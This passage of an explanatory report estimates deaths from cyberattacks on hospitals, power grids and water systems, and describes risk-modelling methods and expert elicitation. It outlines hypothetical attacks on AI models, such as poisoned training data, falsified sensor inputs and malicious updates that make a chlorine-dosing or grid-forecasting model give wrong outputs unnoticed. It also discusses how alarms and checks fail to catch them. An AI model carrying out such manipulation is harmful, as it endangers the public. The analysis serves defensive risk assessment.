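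SecureWorld (2024) points out that the true toll is probably higher because the estimate counts only Medicare patients. That excludes almost everyone under 65. The bills also exclude Medicare members with private plans, whose hospital costs Medicare doesn't pay directly. Even among the remaining patients, the estimate omits those who arrived after the attack began, those whose ambulance went to another hospital, and those who died after going home.

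Estimating deaths among all patients requires an assumption about the younger ones. Suppose the patients in the study make up a quarter of all hospital patients, and the extra risk to the rest is a third as large. The two groups would then have equal numbers of extra deaths, doubling the toll to roughly 140 to 150. Multiplying by four would overstate the toll, because younger patients have a lower baseline risk.

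### Nearby hospitals

In May 2021, ransomware cut off a group of four San Diego hospitals from its electronic records for a month. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examines two hospitals that escaped the attack, each less than a mile from one of the affected hospitals. It compares the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

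| Cardiac arrests that began outside hospital | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Survived | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The fall in good recoveries from 4 in 10 to 1 in 22 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is based on very few patients. Two more good recoveries during the attack would have raised the rate from 4.5 to 14 percent. The fall in survival of any kind, from 40 to 18 percent, could easily be chance (p = 0.24). If it was real, it amounted to about five extra deaths.

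Crowding is a plausible cause. The two hospitals had 15 percent more emergency patients per day during the attack and 16 percent more people in intensive care. Ambulances may also have taken longer to reach the hospitals. But Pham and colleagues lacked complete data on journey times and whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation, so the patients who came during the attack may just have been harder to save.

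McGlave and colleagues studied neighbouring hospitals nationwide and found no significant increase in deaths. For hospitals in the same region as an attacked one, they estimated 0.13 extra deaths per 100 patients, with a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to 0.4. The San Diego result may differ because the two studies counted different people. The national estimate covers patients who were already in the neighbouring hospital when the attack began, so it excludes someone who arrived by ambulance two weeks later in cardiac arrest. The 2023 version also checked patients who arrived in the first week and again found no increase, but five extra deaths among several thousand admissions would be very hard to detect in an average.

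It seems reasonable to assume that an attack on one hospital does little harm to most patients at a neighbouring hospital but may seriously harm the few for whom a delay of minutes matters. An estimate should treat those few, rather than all of the neighbouring hospital's patients, as a separate scenario with a small N, a high b and their own r.

### The NHS in 2017

The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world on May 12, 2017, and infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected trusts had about 6 percent fewer admissions per day in the following week and no significant increase in deaths.

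This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, for three reasons. First, the study counted only deaths in emergency departments, but most patients who die in hospital die on a ward. Second, the numbers were too small to reveal a moderate effect. An average trust had 0.3 such deaths a day, and the 95 percent range for the difference between infected and uninfected trusts went up to 0.1, which would be a rise of about a third, almost the same as the increase in the US study. Third, the attack was milder than the one in San Diego. A researcher found a way to stop it spreading on the first evening, while the San Diego hospitals were without their records for four weeks.

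By contrast, Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that trusts affected by WannaCry scored 7.3 points higher on an index of hospital deaths for 2017. They were studying a different question and called for further investigation. The attack is unlikely to explain the difference. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, 7.3 points over a year equal almost four weeks of normal deaths. To cause that many in one disrupted week, WannaCry would have had to raise mortality nearly fivefold, which people would have noticed. The difference may instead reflect other problems at trusts that had neglected their computers.

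Most of the remaining research can't be used to estimate r. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care, 40 of them qualitative, along with posts from Reddit. They collected 316 kinds of harm to patients but could not say how common any of them was. One reason is that staff normally report such harm through the computer system that the attack has disabled. Medicare's records avoid this problem because the bill shows whether the patient was discharged alive.

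The review is more useful for deciding whom to count as exposed. Alongside patients with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, it identifies people who depend on a digital system and can get worse quickly without it, such as cancer patients partway through radiotherapy and people with diabetes who lose access to their glucose sensors. Many of them are at home when the attack begins, so a count of hospital beds would miss them.

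### Blackouts

On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected from 19 years of records, adjusted for season and weather. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, about 90 extra deaths in total. Mortality did not dip afterwards, so at least some of the people who died because of the blackout would otherwise have lived for more than a few days.

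New York had roughly 150 deaths on an ordinary summer day, so 90 extra deaths over two days imply an r of about 0.3. This is close to the figure for hospital patients, but their baseline risk of death was far higher. More than 6 in 100 of them would have died during their stay anyway, while a New Yorker's chance of dying in any two days was about 4 in 100,000. As a result, there were 90 extra deaths among 8 million people without power, while the rate in the ransomware study would produce the same number among about 7,000 hospital patients.

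Anderson and Bell adjusted for the temperature outdoors, so the 90 deaths they found are in addition to those that the hot August weather would have caused with the power on. But the blackout also stopped air conditioners, so some of the 90 probably died of heat indoors. An estimate for an attack should include these people, since they would have lived if the power had stayed on. This means that r depends on the season, and a value from a hot August shouldn't go into an estimate for a mild April.

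Deaths caused by a blackout are also hard to separate from deaths caused by cold weather. During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of Texans lost power for days in freezing temperatures. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, including 161 from exposure to cold and 22 from road crashes. BuzzFeed News used death records to estimate 702 more deaths than normal, with a range of 426 to 978. Neither figure is a death toll for the blackout, because the storm would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on, such as drivers who crashed on icy roads. Someone who froze in an unheated home might well have survived with power. A better study would compare equally cold neighbourhoods with and without power. Even those neighbourhoods would differ somewhat, because utilities tend to spare areas with hospitals and other critical sites.

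The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 happened in mild weather, so it is a better natural experiment for the effect of losing power alone. But most customers had electricity again by the next morning, so its death toll would be little help in estimating deaths from an outage long enough to exhaust the batteries and generators that keep medical equipment and water pumps running.

### Unsafe water

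Contaminated water can kill people even when the supply is not interrupted. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well in Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people. The *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) found that seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. For years, the operators had written down chlorine readings they had not taken. The water looked normal, and people kept drinking it. The inquiry concluded that automatic chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak.

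Death rates among people sickened by contaminated water vary widely. In Walkerton, about 1 in 330 of the people who fell ill died. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite that had passed through a treatment plant sickened about 403,000 people. Hoxie and colleagues (1997) linked 54 deaths over the next two years to the outbreak, or about 1 in 7,500 of those sickened. Most of those who died had AIDS. An analyst studying a water utility therefore needs to specify what gets into the water and how many customers have weak immune systems, because a single r for "unsafe water" could be wrong by a factor of 20.

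Walkerton is a better comparison than a blackout for some attacks on AI. If an attacker made an AI model report safe chlorine levels when they were too low, the pumps would keep running and nobody would have a reason to boil their water.

### When a system keeps running and gives wrong answers

When ransomware hits a hospital, staff notice and switch to paper, postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. All the values of r from such attacks therefore include the benefit of these fallbacks. If an attacker silently manipulates a system instead, staff don't know to use the fallbacks. The rest of the hospital still works, though, so the harm per patient could be much smaller. No one has directly measured which effect is larger, but research on ordinary medical errors gives some idea.

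*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. When they also saw the output of a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, which raised their error rate by about two-fifths, from 27 to about 38 percent.

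We can estimate deaths from errors using a review of hospital records, *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach et al., 2024). Physicians judged that a diagnostic error had contributed to 6.6 percent of the deaths. If a manipulated model raised the number of such errors by two-fifths, and deaths from them rose in proportion, total deaths would rise by about 3 percent, giving an r of roughly 0.03.

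This figure is rough, and more likely too high than too low. An error that contributed to a death did not necessarily cause it, and reviewers who know that a patient died may find errors more readily. Also, no single AI model advises on every diagnosis. The figure already accounts for clinicians who rejected the bad advice, so analysts should not count those rejections again in Q.

Silent manipulation could cause as many deaths as ransomware despite its lower r, because it can go on for longer. The ransomware studies suggest an r of 0.2 to 0.34, compared with 0.03 for silent manipulation. If both attacks exposed the same number of patients per week, silent manipulation would take 7 to 12 weeks to cause as many deaths as a one-week ransomware outage. Hospitals discover ransomware within hours, but a model that gives slightly worse advice could easily go unnoticed for three months.

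Losing the hospital warning model would do harm by delaying treatment. Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients in New York State and found that the odds of death were 4 percent higher for every hour it took to complete the first set of treatments. A six-hour delay would raise the odds by about 27 percent. For patients with a baseline risk of 18.6 percent, the risk would rise to 22.4 percent, giving an r of 0.2. If only one in five of the high-risk patients had sepsis and waited six hours because of the missing alert, and the others came to no harm, r for the whole group would be about 0.04. That is well below the 0.17 to 0.24 expected if the New Jersey hospitals' entire improvement were lost.

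Even short delays may matter in emergencies. Vanderbilt University researchers found that after a data breach, hospitals took 2.7 minutes longer to give suspected heart attack patients an electrocardiogram and had as many as 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks, according to Krebs on Security (2019). The researchers linked the slowdown to the hospitals' efforts to fix their security, so this is some of the best evidence on a service that keeps running but slightly worse. However, the association between breaches and deaths could also reflect other changes at those hospitals.

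Dosing errors can be far deadlier per patient. In 2000, staff at a cancer hospital in Panama began entering data into their radiotherapy planning software in a new way. The software accepted the data but calculated treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama*, a 2001 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that 28 patients received overdoses. Eight of them had died by May 2001, at least five probably because of the radiation. Nobody had checked the results by hand, and the hospital discovered the error only after patients developed severe side effects. In a case like this, N is the number of people treated before the first injuries become obvious.

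## How can attacks that have never happened be modelled?

Analysts can model a fatal attack on an AI system without any record of one by dividing the attack into steps, estimating each step from whatever evidence exists, and combining the results. Nuclear engineers did the same for reactor accidents that had not yet happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of this method. The study relied on two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees.

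### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with a harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a town's water plant uses an AI model to set the chlorine dose, and the harm is that residents drink water with too little chlorine. For that to happen, the model must set the dose too low and the plant's checks must miss the error. An attacker could cause the low dose by falsifying the sensor readings, changing the software or poisoning the training data. The US Energy Department's cybersecurity office has warned that poisoned data could give a model an incorrect baseline for normal operation, according to Utility Dive. The analyst traces each event back to its causes until reaching events whose probability someone can estimate.

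Two rules combine the probabilities. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use both in a model of cyberattacks:

All steps must succeed (AND): P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Either of two routes is enough (OR): P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

In the first rule, each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The second rule assumes that the routes are independent. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of falsifying the readings and a 20 percent chance of changing the software, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Adding the two chances would give 30 percent, because it double-counts the cases in which both work.

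An event tree starts with the attack and works forwards to its outcomes. Suppose an attacker makes the model set the chlorine dose too low for several days in a town about the size of Walkerton, where contaminated water killed seven people. The probabilities in this example are invented. A separate chlorine alarm catches the problem 80 percent of the time. If it fails, staff who test the water by hand catch the problem half the time. If they miss it too, there is a 10 percent chance that the source water contains dangerous bacteria and causes an outbreak. The health authority recognises the outbreak early half the time.

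| Outcome | Chance | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm works | 0.8 | 0 |
| The alarm fails, but staff find the problem | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Both fail, but the source water is clean | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| Both fail, the source is contaminated, and the warning comes early | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 1 |
| Both fail, the source is contaminated, and the warning comes late | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 7 |

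Multiplying the chance of each outcome by its number of deaths and adding the results gives 0.04 expected deaths per manipulation. In the equation from the first section, Q is 0.1, the chance that the manipulation gets past both the alarm and the staff. The later branches describe severity, which averages 0.4 deaths for each manipulation that gets past both. The fault tree helps estimate P, the chance that an attempt affects the model, so the two diagrams cover every term in the equation except A, the number of attempts per year.

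Power grid operators use AI to forecast demand minutes to hours ahead, to help balance it with supply, and days ahead, to help schedule reserves (CSIS's *AI for the Grid*). If an attacker made the forecast too low, the event tree would branch on whether operators notice, whether the remaining reserves cover the gap, and whether disconnecting some customers stops the problem from spreading. The analyst would need a probability for each branch.

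### When one cause decides every step

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can underestimate how often the whole attack succeeds, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers on average succeed at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. But if half of all attackers are experts who succeed at every step and the other half are beginners who fail at every step, the whole attack succeeds half the time. That is eight times as often, even though the average success rate at each step is still 0.5.

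Real attackers are probably in between. If the better half succeed at each step 80 percent of the time and the worse half 20 percent, the chance that all four steps succeed is about 21 percent.

When an attacker has alternative routes, wrongly assuming that they are independent overstates the chance of success. Four independent routes with a 50 percent chance each give the attacker a 94 percent chance that at least one works, but the chance is only 50 percent if a single cause determines whether all four work.

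Defences can depend on each other too. In the water example, if the alarm reads the sensor that the attacker has falsified, it catches nothing. Q then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and expected deaths per manipulation rise from 0.04 to 0.2. The diagram would show this only if the analyst had checked where the alarm gets its data.

The AND rule is always correct, because each of its probabilities already takes the earlier steps into account. Modellers go wrong when they fill it in with average success rates measured separately. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating all the correlations takes a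 lot of work, since five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45, which is a good reason to prefer a model with few steps.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence directly in a diagram. Each node is a variable, such as "an attacker has compromised the supplier", and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone observes one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the rest.

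Suppose many water plants use a dosing model from the same supplier, and an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has compromised that supplier. If so, each plant has an 80 percent chance of strange doses this week. If not, each has a 5 percent chance because of ordinary faults. After one plant reports strange doses, the chance that the supplier is compromised becomes

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

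| Evidence | Chance that the supplier is compromised | Chance of strange doses at another plant |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 6% |
| Strange doses at one plant | 14% | 15% |
| Strange doses at two plants | 72% | 59% |

An analyst who modelled every plant separately would still put the chance at the third plant at 6 percent.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model helps attackers so much that the risk becomes intolerable. It illustrates the method with phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The attackers in that example use AI as a tool, but the method works equally well when AI is the target.

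Analysts can combine expert opinion with data in the network by treating an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary tests. If an expert puts an attack's chance of success at 20 percent and the analyst gives that estimate the weight of ten tests, it counts as two successes in ten. If attackers then succeed in 4 of 40 real tests, the estimate becomes 6 out of 50, or 12 percent. Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an observed failure to its likely causes, or change one input at a time to see which defence would reduce the risk most.

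The Berkeley researchers prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data. This seems a weak reason, because a simulation can draw from ranges that experts supply, and a network's output is also a guess if its probabilities are guesses. Their complaint that fault trees are too static is stronger, because a network makes it much easier to revise every estimate when new evidence arrives. But networks quickly become hard to fill in as causes are added. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that there may not be enough data for a complex network.

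### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, deal with missing data by asking for less precise estimates. They note that engineers can assess a power system by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an update can change how it behaves.

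The framework starts with a structured list of an AI system's characteristics, including what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. Assessors trace how each characteristic could lead to harm, and also trace possible harms back to the system. For each path, they then choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

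The framework is for general-purpose AI, which could cause harm in a huge number of ways. For a much simpler model that only sets a chlorine dose, an ordinary fault tree may be enough, with the whole model treated as one component and its failure rate taken from security tests. The bands are useful in either case because they show how little the analyst knows. If each of four steps has between a 1 and 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000.

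### GovAI's blackout of 100 million people

The largest attacks are the hardest to estimate from past events. As of March 2026, the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its power grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in 2026, but the plant was minor and the damage was small (Washington Free Beacon, *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*).

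In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), the AI governance research organisation GovAI worked backwards from a harm to its causes, as a fault tree does. It started with $100 billion of economic damage and estimated that, to cause it, attackers would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

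GovAI's blackout would leave 100 million people without power for a week, which is 700 million person-days at about $143 each. That is consistent with the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada, which cut off about 50 million people, mostly for less than two days, and cost an estimated $7 billion, or roughly $70 to $140 per person-day in 2003 dollars. New York had 90 extra deaths in the 2003 blackout, or about 5.6 per million person-days. At the same rate, GovAI's blackout would kill around 4,000 people. The number could well be higher, because many backup batteries and generators would run out within a week.

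GovAI then considered two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage equipment that the grid can't run without, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and keep it going. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. If they differ by a lot, automatic devices disconnect equipment to protect it, which can worsen the mismatch and spread the blackout. Operators restore power to most customers within a day or two of an ordinary cascade, so attackers who want a week-long blackout have to keep disrupting the recovery.

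Coordination seems to be the limit for both ways, because attackers would need to combine many different skills to attack dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither way has a single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The US has 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and attackers can't assume that a method that works at one will work at the next.

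Attackers can make up for unreliable methods by preparing more targets than they need. Suppose they need 40 sites to fail together, and each attack on a site works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least 40 attacks work is 1.5 percent if they prepare 40 and 99 percent if they prepare 50. However, each extra target takes skilled work and gives defenders another chance to discover the plan.

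GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor basis for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which an AI developer must add costly safeguards. An AI system that let unskilled attackers do this much damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to cause such damage, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside open conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would change the risk from them. GovAI suggests that a $10 billion scenario may be more useful, because such attacks appear qualitatively easier.

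The smaller scenario is also easier to check against experience, because $10 billion is close to the cost of the 2003 blackout. It would still be a disaster, since a blackout of that size would kill about 400 people at the New York rate. Both figures exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) already models smaller attacks, including one in which about a million customers lose power.

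GovAI studied AI as a tool for attackers. If attackers instead manipulated an AI system that grid operators rely on, the relationship between damage and blackout size would be the same, but the need to coordinate might limit them less. Dozens of operators could use the same forecasting model, so one malicious update might replace dozens of separate intrusions. But a false forecast doesn't destroy generators, and operators can see actual demand, so manipulating forecasts alone seems more likely to cause a short blackout than a week-long one.

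### Lloyd's and the fifty generators

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge had modelled a blackout of similar size a decade earlier. Their report, *Business Blackout* (2015), starts with a hypothetical attack and works out its consequences. Malicious software destroys 50 generators in the north-eastern US, which removes 18,000 megawatts of supply, about a tenth of what the region needs, and triggers a cascade of failures. The blackout leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. In its announcement of the report, Lloyd's predicted that deaths would rise as health and safety systems failed. It estimated the total cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, according to *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*.

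Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's gave the scenario a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200 years. This is a standard for how rare an event insurers should prepare for, rather than a probability calculated from the steps of the attack. Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, tried to calculate that probability in *Quantifying Improbability*. They listed 244 real power plants with large generators and simulated the attack 500,000 times. In each run, attackers started with the largest plants and had a fixed chance of compromising each one. Each generator in a compromised plant then had a 5 in 7 chance of being destroyed, the ratio in Lloyd's scenario.

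| Attackers' limits | 5% chance at each plant | 10% chance at each plant | 20% chance at each plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 generators | 0.05% | 7.0% | 59.5% |
| At most 50 generators, with the 20 largest plants fully protected | 0.0002% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Any number of large generators | 0.06% | 17.4% | 99.0% |
| Any number of generators of any size | 0.6% | 59.4% | not given |

The percentages in the table are the chances that attackers destroy 18,000 megawatts. The researchers thought 10 percent per plant matched Lloyd's description best, which gives the scenario as written about a 7 percent chance of success. Success becomes far more likely without the limit of 50 generators or with slightly better attackers.

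The chance of success jumps sharply between 10 and 20 percent of plants compromised because the average capacity removed passes the amount needed for the attack to succeed. The large generators can produce about 202,000 megawatts in total. If attackers compromise 10 percent of the plants and destroy five-sevenths of the generators there, they remove about 14,400 megawatts on average, which is too little. At 20 percent, they remove about 28,900 megawatts, which is more than enough. With so many plants, random variation mostly cancels out, so the total removed rarely differs much from the average.

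That reasoning holds only if the plants are compromised independently. Suppose instead that all the plants have the same control equipment, and there is a 5 percent chance that attackers find a flaw in it that lets them compromise every plant. Each plant still has a 5 percent chance of compromise, but the attack now succeeds about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.05 percent, a hundred times as often. For this reason, Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis recommend keeping equipment and procedures varied. The same advice would apply to AI models that many plants buy from one supplier.

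The 7 percent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Attackers would have to try about once every 14 years to match Lloyd's benchmark of 1 in 200 years, and no one knows whether they would try more or less often than that. The figure of 18,000 megawatts is also little better than a guess. Lloyd's based it on a single measurement of peak demand, and the Johns Hopkins researchers didn't test other values. They also assumed that nobody would discover the attackers during months of preparation, which makes success look too likely.

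The comparison between defences is probably more reliable than the percentages. Fully protecting 20 of the 244 plants cuts the weaker attackers' chance of success from 7.0 to 0.1 percent and the stronger attackers' chance from 59.5 to 7.3 percent. If the attackers can destroy any number of generators, the same protection cuts the stronger attackers' chance only from 99 to 86 percent.

### Missing scenarios, vivid details and cascades

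No list of scenarios is complete, so participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, which makes them less suitable for showing that a system is safe. If a model overestimates the probability of the scenarios it lists, as the Johns Hopkins study may, its estimate might not even be a lower bound. Modellers can search for scenarios more systematically, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, or work backwards from the harm. For example, GovAI's argument that $100 billion of damage to the grid requires an enormous blackout holds for any method of attack, including those nobody has thought of. GovAI's conclusion about coordination is less certain because it is based on only two kinds of attack.

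Analysts can also estimate how many scenarios they have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios, another independently lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all possible scenarios. That implies roughly 30 in total, of which the teams have found 25. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to think of the same obvious attacks.

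Axios' *The Big One* (2026) asked seven former officials and security experts to describe a major AI-enabled attack. Detailed answers are easy to imagine and therefore easy to believe, but every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Lloyd's scenario, for example, specifies the loss of 18,000 megawatts from 50 generators. Even attackers who could enter any plant, but chose plants at random, would reach that total with 50 generators only 7 percent of the time. With 62 generators, they would reach it about half the time. Specifying 50 generators made the story more concrete but ruled out most of the ways the attack could succeed. It's better to estimate the chance of a broad class of events, such as the loss of 18,000 megawatts by any means, and keep the story as an illustration.

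Detail can also make an attack look too unlikely. If an analyst divides it into ten steps and gives each a 70 percent chance of success, the product is 3 percent. If the right figure for each step is 90 percent, the product should be 35 percent. Slightly underestimating every step can produce a large error in the result, and the long list of steps makes that result look rigorous.

Finally, a blackout can stop water pumps, ports and hospitals, but there are few measurements of how failures spread between them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead scales up the damage from hurricanes, which disrupt many services at once. Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico about $90 billion, or 87 percent of its yearly economic output, and the *Playbook* estimates the cost if such a storm had hit the whole US. This estimate could be too high for a cyberattack, because a hurricane destroys roads and houses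 that a cyberattack would leave intact. It could also be too low, because Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, while a country that had lost power everywhere would have fewer sources of help.

The Berkeley researchers point out that engineers have used Bayesian networks to model how an accident in one part of an industrial plant spreads to others. Critical services depend on each other in loops, which standard Bayesian networks can't contain. For example, water plants need electricity, and many power stations need water for cooling. Modellers can avoid this problem by giving each service a separate node for every hour, so that power in the first hour affects water in the second, which affects power in the third. But they then have to estimate how long each service lasts without the others, and there is little data on that.

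It may be simpler to estimate deaths from the total toll of a real blackout. New York's 90 extra deaths in 2003 include anyone who died because the blackout disrupted transport or medical care, so the analyst doesn't have to model those effects separately. This method works for a blackout of a day or two, but not for one that outlasts backup supplies.

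## What can expert judgment add, and how far can it be trusted?

Specialists could probably improve on the invented figure that one intruder in 200 tampers with a hospital's warning model. But if they only discuss it in a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person may decide the answer. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from specialists, who answer separately, state how unsure they are and give reasons that others can check.

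### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see each other's answers in between. Suppose a hospital group asks eight specialists how many of every 1,000 network intruders would tamper with the warning model.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes.
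2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group all the answers and reasons, and the experts talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

The experts don't have to agree. The discussion mainly helps them find misunderstandings, such as one expert counting ransomware that happens to shut the model down while the others counted only deliberate tampering. Because they give their second answers privately, they can change their minds without backing down in public, or keep a minority view.

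Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst has to make their ranges comparable. If an expert's best guess is 5 intruders in 1,000, with a range of 2 to 20 and 60 percent confidence, a common way to get a 90 percent range is to stretch each side by 90/60, or 1.5:

Lower end = 5 − 1.5 × (5 − 2) = 0.5

Upper end = 5 + 1.5 × (20 − 5) = 27.5

This is crude because the expert might not accept the new limits, but it is better than treating a 60 percent range and a 90 percent range as the same.

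### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts estimate that 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of intruders, respectively, would tamper with the model. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 percent. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 1 percent. With 12 intrusions a year across the 600 hospitals, the arithmetic mean implies 0.44 cases of tampering a year and the geometric mean 0.12. The choice of mean alone would therefore change expected deaths by a factor of 3.7.

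| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1.7% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is sensitive to a single very high estimate. The geometric mean is sensitive to a single very low one, and is zero if even one expert answers "zero". The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

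The arithmetic mean seems the best choice for expected deaths, because expected deaths weight each possibility by its probability. If each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the average number of cases is 0.44. However, they may not be equally likely to be right, and the expert who said 10 percent accounts for nine-tenths of the result. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Three estimates are too few to tell which assumption is correct, so an analyst should publish each estimate along with the average.

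The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' estimates before or after multiplying them. Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert gives each step a 10 percent chance of success, and another gives each step 1 percent. Averaging first gives 5.5 percent for each step, or 0.3 percent for the whole attack. Multiplying first gives 1 percent for one expert and 0.01 percent for the other, which average 0.5 percent. Averaging first gives too low a result because an expert who gives a high estimate for one step tends to give high estimates for the others, just as a more skilled attacker tends to have a higher chance of success at every step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* avoids this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time in its simulations.

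Best guesses can also be misleading, because experts tend to report the value they find most likely, which may be far from the average. For quantities such as attempts per year, the same study fits a curve whose mean is

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an attacker makes between 1 and 30 attempts, most likely 2, the mean is 6.5. An analyst who used the best guess of 2 in the equation would underestimate A by a factor of more than three.

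### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method at Delft University of Technology that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, but the experts do not. For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

Each expert then gets two scores. The calibration score measures how well the stated percentages match the results. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could be right just by giving a very wide one. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is too poor.

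Suppose the true answers to five of ten test questions fall outside an expert's 90 percent ranges. If those ranges were accurate, five or more misses would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the expert's weight would be close to zero. If this expert had put tampering at 10 percent, and the experts who said 0.1 and 1 percent had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined estimate would be 0.46 percent instead of 3.7 percent.

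Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and information, the weighted answers beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, because the simple average was better calibrated.

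Test questions that resemble the real one are hard to find. An expert who can accurately estimate how many hospitals ransomware hit last year may know little about whether intruders would choose to attack a warning model. Published figures also make poor test questions because some experts will have read them. Unpublished figures from a hospital's own security logs would be better.

### SaferAI's nine attack models

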